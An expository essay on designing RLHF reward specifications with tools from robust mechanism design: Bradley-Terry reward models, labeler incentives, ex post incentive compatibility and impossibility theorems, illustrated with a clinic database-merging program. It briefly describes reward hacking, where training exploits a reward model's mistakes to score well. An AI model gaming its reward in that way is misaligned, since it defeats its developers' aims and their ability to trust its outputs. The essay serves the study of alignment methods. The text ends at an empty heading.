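# Designing reward specifications that hold up without knowing the labelers' beliefs

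## Background: rewards learned from labels, and three things unknown about labelers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good output. Most people can say which of two paragraphs is better, though few could give either one a meaningful score. Developers therefore collect many such choices, fit a second model to predict them, and train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes RLHF as the predominant method for aligning large language models. The people who make the choices are called labelers, though a model can also stand in for a person. The reward specification is the whole rule that turns their choices into a training objective. It covers what labelers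 are asked, how they are paid, how their answers are combined, and how values are inferred from those answers.

Two labelers can give the same answer for different reasons. One may have read the output and liked it, while the other misread it or guessed what most people would say to get the bonus for agreeing. The designer sees only the answer. An auctioneer has a similar problem, seeing bids but not the reasoning behind them. Robust mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules without assuming that anyone knows what the participants believe. Its tools are an obvious thing to try on labelers, but economists built them for bidders, voters and traders, and a labeler can be wrong about more things than a bidder usually is.

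### From comparisons to a reward

The raw data are triples: a prompt $s$, the output $y_w$ that a labeler chose, and the output $y_l$ that lost. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r(s,y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,y_1) - r(s,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

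If two answers to the same question, A and B, have scores of 2 and 1, the gap is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the formula predicts that 73 labelers in 100 will choose A. A gap of 3 gives 95 in 100, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Conversely, if 73 in 100 chose A, the gap must be $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. Scores of 12 and 11 would fit just as well as 2 and 1, because comparisons reveal only the gap between scores.

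Counting votes pair by pair would be hopeless in practice, since a language model almost never writes the same long answer twice. Developers therefore train a neural network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a score. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all comparisons of

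$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(s,y_w) - r_\theta(s,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores A one point above B. Each vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss, with a gradient of 0.27 toward a wider gap, and each vote for B adds 1.31, with a gradient of 0.73 toward a narrower one. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1.

This approach treats every vote as a noisy signal of one hidden score. Rawat points out that when labelers differ in taste, the fitted score results from an implicit aggregation rule and is not a neutral "human preference".

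Then comes the training proper. Developers start from a model that they have already tuned on examples of good answers (the reference model) and adjust it by reinforcement learning so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(s,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference model's distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is unreliable on outputs far from those they fitted it on. Without the penalty, training produces outputs that score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which practitioners call reward hacking.

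The solution multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B start out equally likely and A's score $r$ is 1 higher than B's, then $\lambda = 0.5$ makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, and $\lambda = 0.1$ makes it about 22,000 times as likely. So a preference that 27 in 100 labelers did not share can become near-certain behaviour, and errors in the scores are amplified in exactly the same way.

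Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons in one step. It applies the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same labels, so questions about what the labels mean still apply.

### Human and AI labelers in 2026

Anthropic still pays people to choose between outputs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus.

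Developers now use written principles alongside the comparisons. According to the same system card, the later stages of training aimed to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should act. The card's account of training does not separate what comes from workers' choices from what comes from the constitution. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as its formal framework for model behaviour. A revision of October 2026, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI writes the document, sets boundaries in it and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's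 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Rawat describes two ways a model can apply such principles to particular outputs. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own outputs against a short list of principles, and AI-generated comparisons then replace human labels on harmlessness. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Lee and colleagues tested in 2023, an off-the-shelf language model labels the pairs directly. Lee and colleagues reported that this worked about as well as human labels for summaries and dialogue. Both methods save labelers' wages, but Rawat points out that the preferences in the reward then trace back to whichever artifact produced the labels, and no longer to a sample of people.

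### Three unknowns in one long program

Suppose a clinic wants a program that merges its two patient databases. A model writes two candidates, A and B, each about four thousand lines long. A labeler has fifteen minutes to choose between them, which is enough time to read the summary at the top, open a few files and run both programs on some sample records. A is tidier and has better comments, but when two patients share a name and date of birth, it wrongly deletes one patient's records, and the sample contains no such pair.

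Unknown (a) is what the labeler believes an output is or does. Suppose a labeler would give a tidy program that merges correctly a score of 5, the clumsier program B a score of 4, and a program that deletes patients a score of −3. Program A deletes patients, but the labeler believes it is the tidy, correct program, so they compare 5 with 4 and choose A with probability 0.73. A labeler with the same values who knew about the deletions would compare −3 with 4 and choose A less than once in a thousand times. The reward model learns a gap of +1 where the labeler's own values imply −7. The comparisons don't reveal the error, and adding a hundred labelers who skim in the same way would only make the +1 estimate more certain, because the factual mistake is shared, not random. Experiments have found mistakes of this kind.

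Unknown (b) is how the labeler expects other labelers to answer and the labels to be used. Suppose the developer pays a bonus whenever two labelers agree, and one labeler has looked harder than most and thinks B is better. If this labeler expects a 70% chance that the other person will pick the tidy A, then answering "A" earns the bonus 70% of the time and answering "B" earns it 30% of the time. Another labeler who has the same opinion of the two programs, but expects only a 40% chance that the other person will pick A, does better by answering "B". The developer receives two different labels and cannot tell whether the two people disagree about the programs or about what other labelers will pick. Expectations about use can also change the labels. Someone who expects to work with the finished coding model may vote for a favourite style on every pair, whatever the question was, and someone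 who suspects that nobody will look at the labels may just click through. Rawat counts inattention, strategy, ideology and the platform's contracting process among the things that shape feedback before any reward model exists.

Unknown (c) is how the labeler would judge a novel output, meaning one unlike those on which the developer collected labels. Suppose every program in the labeled data was a few thousand lines long and ran once, when a person started it. After more training, the model responds to the clinic's request by setting up a group of AI agents that keep the two databases in sync for months, making changes as they see fit. The reward model still scores this output, even though no label provides evidence about whether it is a good answer. After a full and accurate explanation, the labeler might welcome it, refuse it, or want conditions that nobody has thought of yet. The labeler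 may also have no settled opinion to discover.

Coverage is how well the labelled examples span the outputs on which a developer will use the reward. For outputs outside that coverage, the scores come from something other than the labels. Rawat gives a small example in which the rewards are known and the only difficulty is missing data. The task is to decide when to replace an engine. The log covers three of the four combinations of mileage and action, but leaves out replacing the engine at high mileage, which is what the best policy does. One standard method gives the missing combination a value of 0 and another gives it −2.8, while the true value is 4.3. Both wrong values come from the methods' built-in ways of filling gaps.

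The three unknowns need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because a strange output is often also hard to understand. A line-by-line audit of program A would correct what the labeler believes about A, but would not help with a labeler who is guessing other people's votes. Flat pay would remove the reason to chase agreement, but would not reveal the deleted patients. Collecting labels on the group of agents would bring it within coverage, but would also raise unknown (a) in a worse form, since fifteen minutes is a poor basis for judging what a system will do over several months.

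Replacing the human labeler with a model changes the unknowns but doesn't remove them. A model can read all four thousand lines of code and still misjudge what they do when they run. How it "expects" its labels to be used depends on its training and the information in its instructions. Its judgment of a novel output is as unchecked as the reward model's score.

### The vocabulary of mechanism design

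Mechanism design studies rules for people who know things that the rule-maker does not. The rule-maker is called the designer, and the people are called participants. A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that maps the participants' reports to an outcome and to payments. In an auction, for example, the reports are bids and the outcome is who gets the object. When a reward is learned from labels, the developer is the designer, the labelers are the participants, and the outcome is the reward that the whole procedure produces, or the model trained on it.

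A participant's payoff type is the part of their private information that affects what outcomes are worth. Values are private if each participant's own information alone determines what an outcome is worth to them, as with a preference for short comments in code. Values are interdependent if other people's information matters too. For example, if one labeler reads the half of program A that handles names and another reads the half that writes to disk, what the program is worth to each depends on what both have found.

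Participants also have beliefs about each other's payoff types, about each other's beliefs about those types, and so on. A type space lists the possible payoff types and the beliefs that may go with each. The two labelers who both preferred B, one expecting a 70% vote for A and the other 40%, have the same payoff type but different beliefs, so a type space that describes them needs two entries.

Textbook models usually make this list much shorter by assuming that participants have a common prior and that this prior is common knowledge. A common prior is a single probability distribution that every participant starts from and then adjusts for private information. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If both assumptions hold and the designer also knows the prior, beliefs are no longer a separate problem. In the simplest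 models, the designer can then use a labeler's opinion of the programs to calculate what that labeler expects everyone else to answer.

Honest reporting can be a participant's best choice in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by being honest, given their beliefs, if the others are honest too. In the stronger sense, honesty is best whatever the others do, and the mechanism is called strategyproof. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 60 to me. If the highest rival bid is 50, an honest bid wins with a profit of 10, and no other bid would earn more, because my bid does not set the price I pay. If the highest rival bid is 70, I could win only by overbidding, at a loss of 10, so honesty is again best and I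 don't need to predict the other bids.

Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes an auction in which honest bidding depends entirely on the buyers' beliefs. Two buyers each know what an object is worth to them, somewhere between 0 and 1. Half the time the two values are identical, and otherwise they are drawn independently. The higher bidder gets the object and pays the full bid. Each buyer must also accept a side bet with the seller, receiving 1 if the two bids are identical and paying 1 if they differ. An honest buyer who puts the chance of identical values at one half expects to break even on the bet. A buyer who bids below their value is certain to lose the bet, and the loss outweighs anything saved on the price. Honest bidding is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller collects the object's full value.

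Suppose a buyer instead believes the chance of identical values is 40%. Honest bidding then loses 0.2 on average, so this buyer stays away, even though only the buyer's belief has changed and the object is worth the same as before. Carroll remarks that nobody should expect to see such an auction in practice, and that the theorists who developed mechanisms of this kind did not propose them as serious prescriptions. A bonus for agreeing with another labeler is similar enough to this auction to be worrying.

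When labelers' values are interdependent, even the strongest honesty requirement has to assume that the other labelers report honestly. If the labeler who read the other half of the program lies about it, I am misinformed about what the program is worth to me, and it makes little sense to ask for a rule under which that makes no difference. Economists use a related requirement. A mechanism is ex post incentive compatible if honesty is best for each participant whatever the others' payoff types are, provided the others report honestly. This requirement does not depend on participants' beliefs about how likely those payoff types are.

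### The Wilson doctrine

*An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) traces concern about mechanisms that rely on beliefs to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1972 discussed the need for mechanisms that do not depend on any assumed distribution of participants' willingness to pay. In 1985, the economist Robert Wilson wrote that trading rules should be "belief-free".

Two years later, *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (Wilson, 1987) surveyed what game theory had to offer on auctions and bargaining. Wilson credited the theory with working out the consequences of trading rules that all participants presumably know, but faulted it for also treating other things as common knowledge, such as one person's probability estimate of another's preferences. In a widely quoted passage, Wilson concluded, "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the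 theory approximate reality."

Over the following decades, this became a slogan with a somewhat different meaning. In 2000, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin asked for "detail-free" auction rules, which do not depend on functional forms or on the distribution of participants' information. By 2002 and 2003, several economists, including Maskin, were calling this idea the "Wilson doctrine." Carroll calls the attribution murky. The 1987 passage is about what an analyst may assume when studying a mechanism, while detail-freeness is about what the mechanism's rules may depend on, and neither implies the other. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with the doctrine in spirit but was surprised to be credited with it.

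A rule for paying labelers can be nearly free of details and still not be robust. The rule "One dollar if your answer matches another labeler's" mentions no probabilities and would be worded the same in any country and on any task, yet whether it rewards honesty depends on what each labeler expects the others to say. Robust contracts can also be long and complicated. As Carroll notes, people often make contracts robust by tediously listing every contingency they can imagine.

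Bergemann and Morris took the 1987 passage literally. They used an idea John Harsanyi published in the late 1960s, that assuming less common knowledge amounts to working with a larger type space, the list of what participants may believe. A designer can therefore write down the common-knowledge assumptions hidden in a model and relax them by adding to that list. In *Robust mechanism design*, the 2005 article that gave the approach its name, they asked when a rule that works for every such list must be ex post incentive compatible.

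To meet Wilson's demand, the designer of a reward specification has to make a series of decisions, each of which limits the next. The designer first chooses what the specification must guarantee and which labeler beliefs the guarantee must cover. The designer then decides how to elicit labels, including what to pay for them when nobody can check the right answer, and how to combine them, preferably by a rule under which no labeler gains by misreporting. From the combined answers, the designer has to infer what outputs are worth, including outputs that labelers misread or never saw. Several reward functions will usually fit all the data collected, so the designer must still choose what to train towards. Stronger assumptions about the labelers would give a better result at every step, so the designer must also decide how much to assume and consider what will happen if an assumption is false.

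## Choosing the guarantee: what robust mechanism design promises and which unknowns it covers

A designer who knows what participants believe can often do much better than one who does not. In Carroll's auction with the side bet, the seller always collects the higher of the two buyers' values. That value averages 2/3 when the values are independent and 1/2 when they coincide, so revenue averages 7/12, or about 0.58. A plain second-price auction collects the lower value, which averages 5/12, or about 0.42. Knowing the buyers' beliefs therefore raises revenue by 40%.

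But the seller has to be right about the buyers' beliefs. If both buyers put the chance of a match at 40% instead of one half, both stay away and the seller earns nothing. The seller could raise the bet's payout on a match to 1.5, which lets a buyer who believes 40% break even. But if the true chance is one half, the higher payout costs the seller 0.25 per buyer, and revenue falls to about 0.08. The plain auction would have earned five times as much, and the seller would not have had to guess the buyers' beliefs.

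Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how general the trick is. If buyers with different values also hold sufficiently different beliefs about their rivals, the seller can attach a bet to each possible bid. Each bet breaks even under the beliefs that go with that value and loses under the others, so a buyer who lies about their value has to take a losing bet. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, credit Zvika Neeman with noticing that this requires everyone to know which preferences go with which beliefs. That assumption seems very unlikely to hold among labelers. Two people may both expect 70% of their colleagues to pick program A, while one of them likes A and the other likes B. No bet on the colleagues' votes can distinguish these two people. Peer scoring, where a labeler's pay depends on other labelers' answers, has the same problem.

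### Honest given one's beliefs, or honest whatever the facts

To do without such knowledge, a designer needs a stronger definition of an honest rule. Write $\theta_i$ for participant $i$'s payoff type, $\theta_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $\theta$ for the whole list. The designer wants to carry out a rule $f$ that picks an outcome $f(\theta)$ for each list, and $u_i(y,\theta)$ is what outcome $y$ is worth to participant $i$. Suppose $i$ has a belief $\pi_i$ about the others. The rule is interim incentive compatible if, for every payoff type and belief in the type space and every possible lie $\theta_i'$,

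$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta)\big]$$

"Interim" refers to the moment when participants know their own information but not other people's. Ex post incentive compatibility drops the average and requires the inequality to hold case by case:

$$u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta) \ \ge\ u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta_{-i}$$

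Suppose a labeler who lies gains 3 if the other labeler has found a bug and loses 1 if not. A labeler who thinks the chance that the other has found a bug is $p$ expects to gain $3p-(1-p)=4p-1$ from lying, so honesty is best when $p$ is below 1/4. The reward rule is interim incentive compatible for a workforce in which no labeler's $p$ exceeds 1/4. It isn't ex post incentive compatible, because a labeler gains by lying when the other has found a bug.

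Bergemann and Morris asked in 2005 when a rule that works on every type space must pass the ex post test. Passing the test is sufficient because if honesty is at least as good as lying in every case, it is at least as good on average, whatever probabilities a participant assigns to the cases. Whether passing is necessary is less obvious, because a designer could ask participants about their beliefs as well as their payoff types and use the answers to keep them honest.

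When the designer has exactly one acceptable outcome for each list of payoff types, labelers' answers about their beliefs are useless. Some type space contains a labeler who is certain that the other has found a bug. This labeler can imitate someone who is just as certain but has a different payoff type. Because $f$ depends only on payoff types, the labeler is choosing between $f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$ and $f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})$ for one known $\theta_{-i}$, and honesty is optimal exactly when the ex post inequality holds there. Repeating this argument for every $\theta_{-i}$ the labeler could be certain of gives the full ex post condition.

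Payments complicate the equivalence, because a designer may not care exactly what each labeler earns. It still holds in what Bergemann and Morris call separable environments, where an outcome splits into a common part, which the designer's goal determines, and a separate part for each participant, which matters only to that participant and can be set independently of the others. Money is the usual example of a separate part. Given a scheme that works on every type space, the designer can look up what it pays a labeler who is certain that the others' payoff types are $\theta_{-i}$, when they really are, and pay that amount to any labeler with the same payoff type, regardless of beliefs. The new scheme is ex post incentive compatible and leads to the same choices. In an earlier version of the article, Bergemann and Morris note that when payments are unrestricted, the designer can fully extract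 participants' beliefs. The remaining difficulty is to separate people who share beliefs but differ in payoff type, like the two labelers who both expect 70%.

The equivalence can fail when payments must balance. A developer who divides a fixed bonus pool among labelers faces this constraint and can't set each labeler's payment separately, because an extra dollar for one comes out of the others' share. In some such cases, a designer can achieve the goal on every type space even though no ex post incentive compatible rule achieves it.

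It can also fail when the designer would accept more than one outcome. Carroll gives an example, adapted from Bergemann and Morris, with two participants and six outcomes. Call the participants the shortlister, whose payoff type is K or L, and the picker, whose payoff type is P or Q. Their payoffs are:

| | a | b | c | a′ | b′ | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlister K | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
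| Shortlister L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picker P | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Picker Q | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the shortlister is L, the designer wants c with picker P and c′ with picker Q. If the shortlister is K, either a or b is acceptable with P, and either a′ or b′ with Q. Suppose the designer asks only for payoff types. To stop K from posing as L, whichever picker K faces, the rule has to choose a with P and b′ with Q. But then P gains by posing as Q when facing K, because b′ is worth 2 to P and a is worth only 1.

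Now suppose the shortlister chooses one of the pairs {a, a′}, {b, b′} and {c, c′}, and the picker chooses from that pair. P always takes the outcome without the prime, and Q takes the one with it. L offers the c pair. K offers the a pair if P seems more likely and the b pair if Q does. The designer gets an acceptable outcome whatever anyone believes, without a rule that passes the ex post test. Many developers have similar latitude because they would accept any of several reward functions, so insisting on ex post honesty may rule out designs that would serve them well. How much they could gain by dropping that requirement is mostly an open question. Carroll notes that theorists have fully solved the worst-case problem in only a few such models, and in one of them, Chung and Ely's auction, the seller gains nothing from the latitude.

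### When every equilibrium has to be good

Ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium, but other, much worse equilibria may also exist. *Robust Implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2003) gives a small example that adapts easily to labeling. One labeler checks the half of a program that handles names, and another checks the half that writes to disk. Each half is sound or faulty, and there are four repair plans, one for each combination. Both labelers want the program fixed. Each gets 3 if the designer picks the right plan, 1 if the plan is wrong about both halves, and 0 if it is wrong about only one.

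If both labelers report honestly, the designer always picks the right plan. Now suppose each expects the other to swap the answers, ticking "sound" for faulty and "faulty" for sound. If both do this, the designer picks the opposite plan and each labeler gets 1. If one switches to honest answers, the designer picks a plan that is wrong about one half, and that labeler gets 0. So both keep misreporting, even though they have identical interests and each has full information about their own half.

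One repair is to have the first labeler also state whether the second is reporting straight or reversed, and to flip the second report if it is reversed. This works if the whole workforce follows one convention, but it can fail if one group answers straight, another answers in reverse, and labelers are occasionally paired across groups. If mixed pairs are rare enough, each labeler still does best by answering as they would with their usual partner, so a mixed pair can produce the wrong plan. Bergemann and Morris find that no single finite mechanism gets this example right on every type space.

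They call the stronger demand robust implementation: one mechanism has to deliver the right outcome in every equilibrium on every type space. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, worked out when this is possible. Their main example has $I$ participants deciding how much of a shared good to provide. Each has a payoff type between 0 and 1, and a unit of the good is worth this much to participant $i$:

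$$\theta_i + \gamma \sum_{j \ne i} \theta_j$$

The number $\gamma$ measures interdependence. At $\gamma=0$ values are private, and at $\gamma=1$ everybody's information matters equally to everybody. Payments that generalize the second-price auction make honesty ex post incentive compatible for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Under these payments, a participant who knows that the others are misreporting does best to report

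$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \gamma \sum_{j \ne i} (\theta_j - \theta_j')$$

Each participant corrects for the others' lies. If the others underreport, $i$ raises their own report to bring the total back to where it should be.

Whether lying can persist depends on the size of these corrections. Nobody can misreport by more than 1, since payoff types lie between 0 and 1. So no sensible report is further than $\gamma(I-1)$ from the truth. Everyone can work this out, and a participant who expects errors of at most $\gamma(I-1)$ from the others makes a correction of at most $(\gamma(I-1))^2$, then $(\gamma(I-1))^3$, and so on. The errors shrink to nothing if $\gamma(I-1)$ is below 1. Allowing for negative $\gamma$, the condition is

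$$|\gamma| < \frac{1}{I-1}$$

$\gamma$ has to be below 1/4 with 5 labelers and below 1/100 with 101. In both cases, a labeler's own information has to matter more to them than everyone else's combined. The bound tightens as the group grows because there are more colleagues whose possible lies need correcting.

Even below the bound, the guarantee requires labelers to reason through many rounds. With 5 labelers and $\gamma=0.2$, the largest possible error shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each round, so it is still about 0.11 after ten rounds and near 0.01 only after twenty. Bergemann and Morris don't assume that anyone knows anyone's beliefs, but they still assume common knowledge that everyone is rational. People doing piecework on a data platform probably don't reason about each other to a depth of twenty layers.

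Above the bound, asking more elaborate questions does not help. Bergemann and Morris prove that if asking only for payoff types fails to give robust implementation, every other mechanism fails too. At $\gamma = 1/4$ with 5 labelers, a labeler with payoff type 0 who is certain that all the others have type 1 values the good at exactly 1. So does a labeler with payoff type 1 who is certain that all the others have type 0. The two therefore have the same preferences and may behave identically under any rule. In *Robust virtual implementation*, Bergemann and Morris extend this to every pair of payoff types once $|\gamma|$ reaches $1/(I-1)$. No mechanism can then guarantee different behavior from any pair of types, and requiring the right outcome only with probability close to 1 does not help either.

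This is awkward for labeling, because developers would most like labelers who all just want the correct answer, which is the case $\gamma=1$. Honesty is then ex post incentive compatible without any payments, since nobody gains by misleading colleagues who want the same thing. But $\gamma=1$ violates the bound for any group of two or more, so the designer can't exclude equilibria like the reversed forms. A shared convention of skimming, or of always preferring the longer answer, might persist for a similar reason. With private values, by contrast, the bad equilibria disappear without further work if honesty is strictly best for each labeler.

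### When a labeler knows more than one thing

So far each payoff type has been a single number. But a labeler who has looked at program A knows at least how likely it is to delete a patient and how pleasant it is to read. The other labelers may care about the deletion risk but not about this labeler's taste in comments. Bikhchandani likewise argues that one number cannot capture everything in a buyer's private information that matters to the buyer and to everyone else.

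In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved that when values are interdependent and labelers' information has several dimensions, generically the only deterministic rules that pass the ex post test are constant, meaning they pick the same program whatever the labelers report. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, but almost any small change to the value functions eliminates them. The result holds even if the designer can pay whatever amounts are needed.

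To see where the trouble comes from, suppose two labelers report on a choice between A and B, and labeler 2's report is fixed. Labeler 1's payment can depend on whether the rule picks A or B, but not otherwise on labeler 1's report, or labeler 1 would report whatever pays most. So labeler 1 in effect faces a price for A, and the rule has to switch from B to A exactly where A becomes worth that price to labeler 1. At the switching point labeler 1 is indifferent between A and B and, by the same argument, so is labeler 2.

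Suppose labeler 1's findings change to include slightly more deletion risk and just enough extra readability to make up for it in labeler 1's eyes. Labeler 1 is still indifferent, so the rule is still at the switching point, and labeler 2 must be indifferent too. The two labelers must therefore accept the same exchange rate between risk and readability. The designer can close some of the gap between their rates by adjusting labeler 2's price as labeler 1's report changes, and can close all of it if values add up across findings. But usually the importance of one labeler's finding depends on what the other has found. The proof by Jehiel and colleagues turns the requirement of equal exchange rates into a system of differential equations, which generic value functions do not satisfy.

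A similar obstacle arises even when the designer knows the participants' beliefs. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, had already found it for efficient rules under ordinary interim incentive compatibility. When information has several dimensions, such rules exist only in special cases, such as private values. Bikhchandani, summarizing this line of work, adds that participants' signals are independent, so there are no correlations for side bets to exploit.

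Without payments, even less is possible. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, consider two people choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth $\theta_i + \beta\theta_j$ to person $i$, where $\theta_i$ is that person's information, $\theta_j$ is the other person's, and both lie between −1 and 1. Take $\beta = 1/2$ and suppose person 1's information is −0.2. If person 2's is 0.8, the risky option is worth 0.2 to person 1 and 0.7 to person 2. If person 2's is 0.3, it is worth −0.05 to person 1 and 0.2 to person 2. Person 2 prefers the risky option in both cases, so a rule that chose "risky" in the first and "safe" in the second would give person 2 a reason to report 0.8 instead of 0.3. The rule must therefore make the same choice in both cases, even though person 1's preference changes. Similar constraints connect all the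 regions of agreement and disagreement, leaving only constant rules, which make the same choice whatever people report.

The argument works for any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, even when each person's information is one-dimensional. The only exceptions are private values ($\beta=0$) and common values ($\beta=1$). With just two options, randomizing does not help either. Labelers on flat pay who care how the model turns out are in roughly this position, because they disagree somewhat about what they want and each has seen something the others have not. As Feng and colleagues put it, two such people are enough to disrupt ex post implementation.

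One way out is to consider only private goods, where each buyer cares only about what that buyer receives. Bikhchandani constructed non-trivial ex post rules for this case. A reward model shared by all users isn't a private good, although a model tuned separately for each user comes closer. Another way out is to weaken the test. In *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007) require only that honesty be best given what the mechanism reveals about the others, and they give an example in which this works. A developer who controls what labelers learn about each other's answers could try something similar, but the example doesn't provide a general method.

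### Which unknowns the guarantee covers

Robust mechanism design was built for unknown (b), what labelers expect of each other and of how the labels will be used. Under an ex post incentive compatible rule, a developer doesn't need to know whether a labeler expects 70% or 40% of colleagues to pick program A, or what labelers believe about one another's expectations.

The guarantees offer less protection against uncertainty about how labelers expect their labels to be used. In all these models the participants know the mechanism and believe that the designer will stick to it. A labeler who suspects that nobody reads the labels doubts the rule itself, and that doubt isn't among the beliefs about colleagues' payoff types that the guarantees cover. Publishing the rule and keeping to it would help, but developers often can't, because they collect the labels before deciding everything the reward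 model will be used for.

A designer can treat unknown (a), what a labeler believes an output does, as interdependent information. Each labeler gets a signal from inspecting the program, and everyone's signals bear on what the program is worth. This is a reasonable model of five people who have each read a different fifth of the code, but the limits above apply. If every equilibrium has to be good, interdependence is subject to a bound of 1/4, and if the labelers also differ in taste, possibly only constant rules remain.

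Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only whether labelers report their signals honestly, and those signals may all be wrong. None of the clinic's labelers saw program A delete a patient, so even a perfect mechanism would collect honest reports that A works.

One branch of the field comes closer to covering unknown (a) because it assumes the designer is uncertain about what participants know. Carroll describes an auction by Brooks and Du in which the object is worth the same to all buyers, and the seller maximizes worst-case revenue over everything the buyers might have learned about it. In their solution, a buyer's chance of winning is proportional to their bid, though the seller sometimes keeps the object, and the payment formulas are complicated. The seller must also start with a probability distribution over the object's value. A developer might be able to supply one for another database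 script of a familiar kind, but for a group of AI agents that edits patient records for months, that distribution is most of what the developer is trying to find out.

The remaining unknown is (c), how a labeler would judge a novel output, which the theory assumes is known. Bergemann and Morris allow any beliefs among the participants but hold fixed the payoff types and the functions $u_i$ that translate those types into values. Carroll objects to this even for ordinary economic problems, because ex post implementation effectively requires the designer to specify exactly what participants may know about their payoffs. Outside the case of private values, Carroll finds it hard to think of many practical situations where this is realistic. For a novel output, the designer does not know what values $u_i$ would give.

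### Putting unfamiliar outputs into the payoff type

A theorist could reasonably reply that the mathematics doesn't limit how large a payoff type can be. Let $\theta_i$ be labeler $i$'s complete schedule of values, with an entry for every output a model could produce, including those nobody has seen yet. Then $u_i(y,\theta)$ is just the entry for $y$, so the designer trivially knows how types translate into values. Voting theorists routinely do something similar when they allow every possible ranking of the candidates. Formally, a rich enough set of payoff types can therefore cover unknown (c).

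If ten yes-or-no features describe a program completely, there are 1,024 possible programs, and a payoff type that values each one separately has 1,024 dimensions. If labelers also have evidence that matters to one another, the designer faces the impossibility theorem of Jehiel and colleagues, which already applies at two dimensions.

If values are private, the designer has an easier task. Payments in the style of a second-price auction can keep honesty optimal when labelers care about the outcome, but they require asking for all 1,024 values. Carroll cites a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s: without payments or restrictions on preferences, essentially the only strategyproof, non-random way to choose is dictatorship. Strategyproof methods for training on labels avoid this result by restricting preferences in some way.

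The designer could reduce 1,024 numbers to about ten by assuming that a program's value is the sum of its features' values. But this assumes how a labeler would judge combinations that no labeler has judged, which is unknown (c). The assumption may be sensible, and if values also add up across labelers' findings, the theorem may not even apply. Support for the assumption has to come from psychology, data or the designer's own judgement, since mechanism design provides no reason to believe it.

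Another problem seems to me more serious than the dimensions. A payoff type is information the participant already has when asked to report it. A labeler who has never thought about a group of agents spending months editing patient records has no number for it. One could define the entry as what the labeler would conclude after a full explanation and a week's thought, but the labeler doesn't know that number today either, so no rule can reward reporting it honestly. The developer would have to supply the explanation and the week, which is an expensive way to collect labels and brings back unknown (a), since somebody has to get the explanation right.

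Some robust designs need only a rough assumption about preferences. Carroll describes a model by Alexander Frankel in which a teacher grades a class and the school knows only that the teacher, like the school, prefers to give higher grades to better students. In the design with the best worst case, the school sets how many of each grade the teacher must give. A developer could similarly require each labeler to give the top mark to exactly 20 outputs in every 100. This corrects for harshness, leniency or a bias towards high marks without anyone having to measure them. It still relies on labelers being able to tell which outputs are better, and it gives no information about outputs outside the batch.

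### When the labelers are AI models

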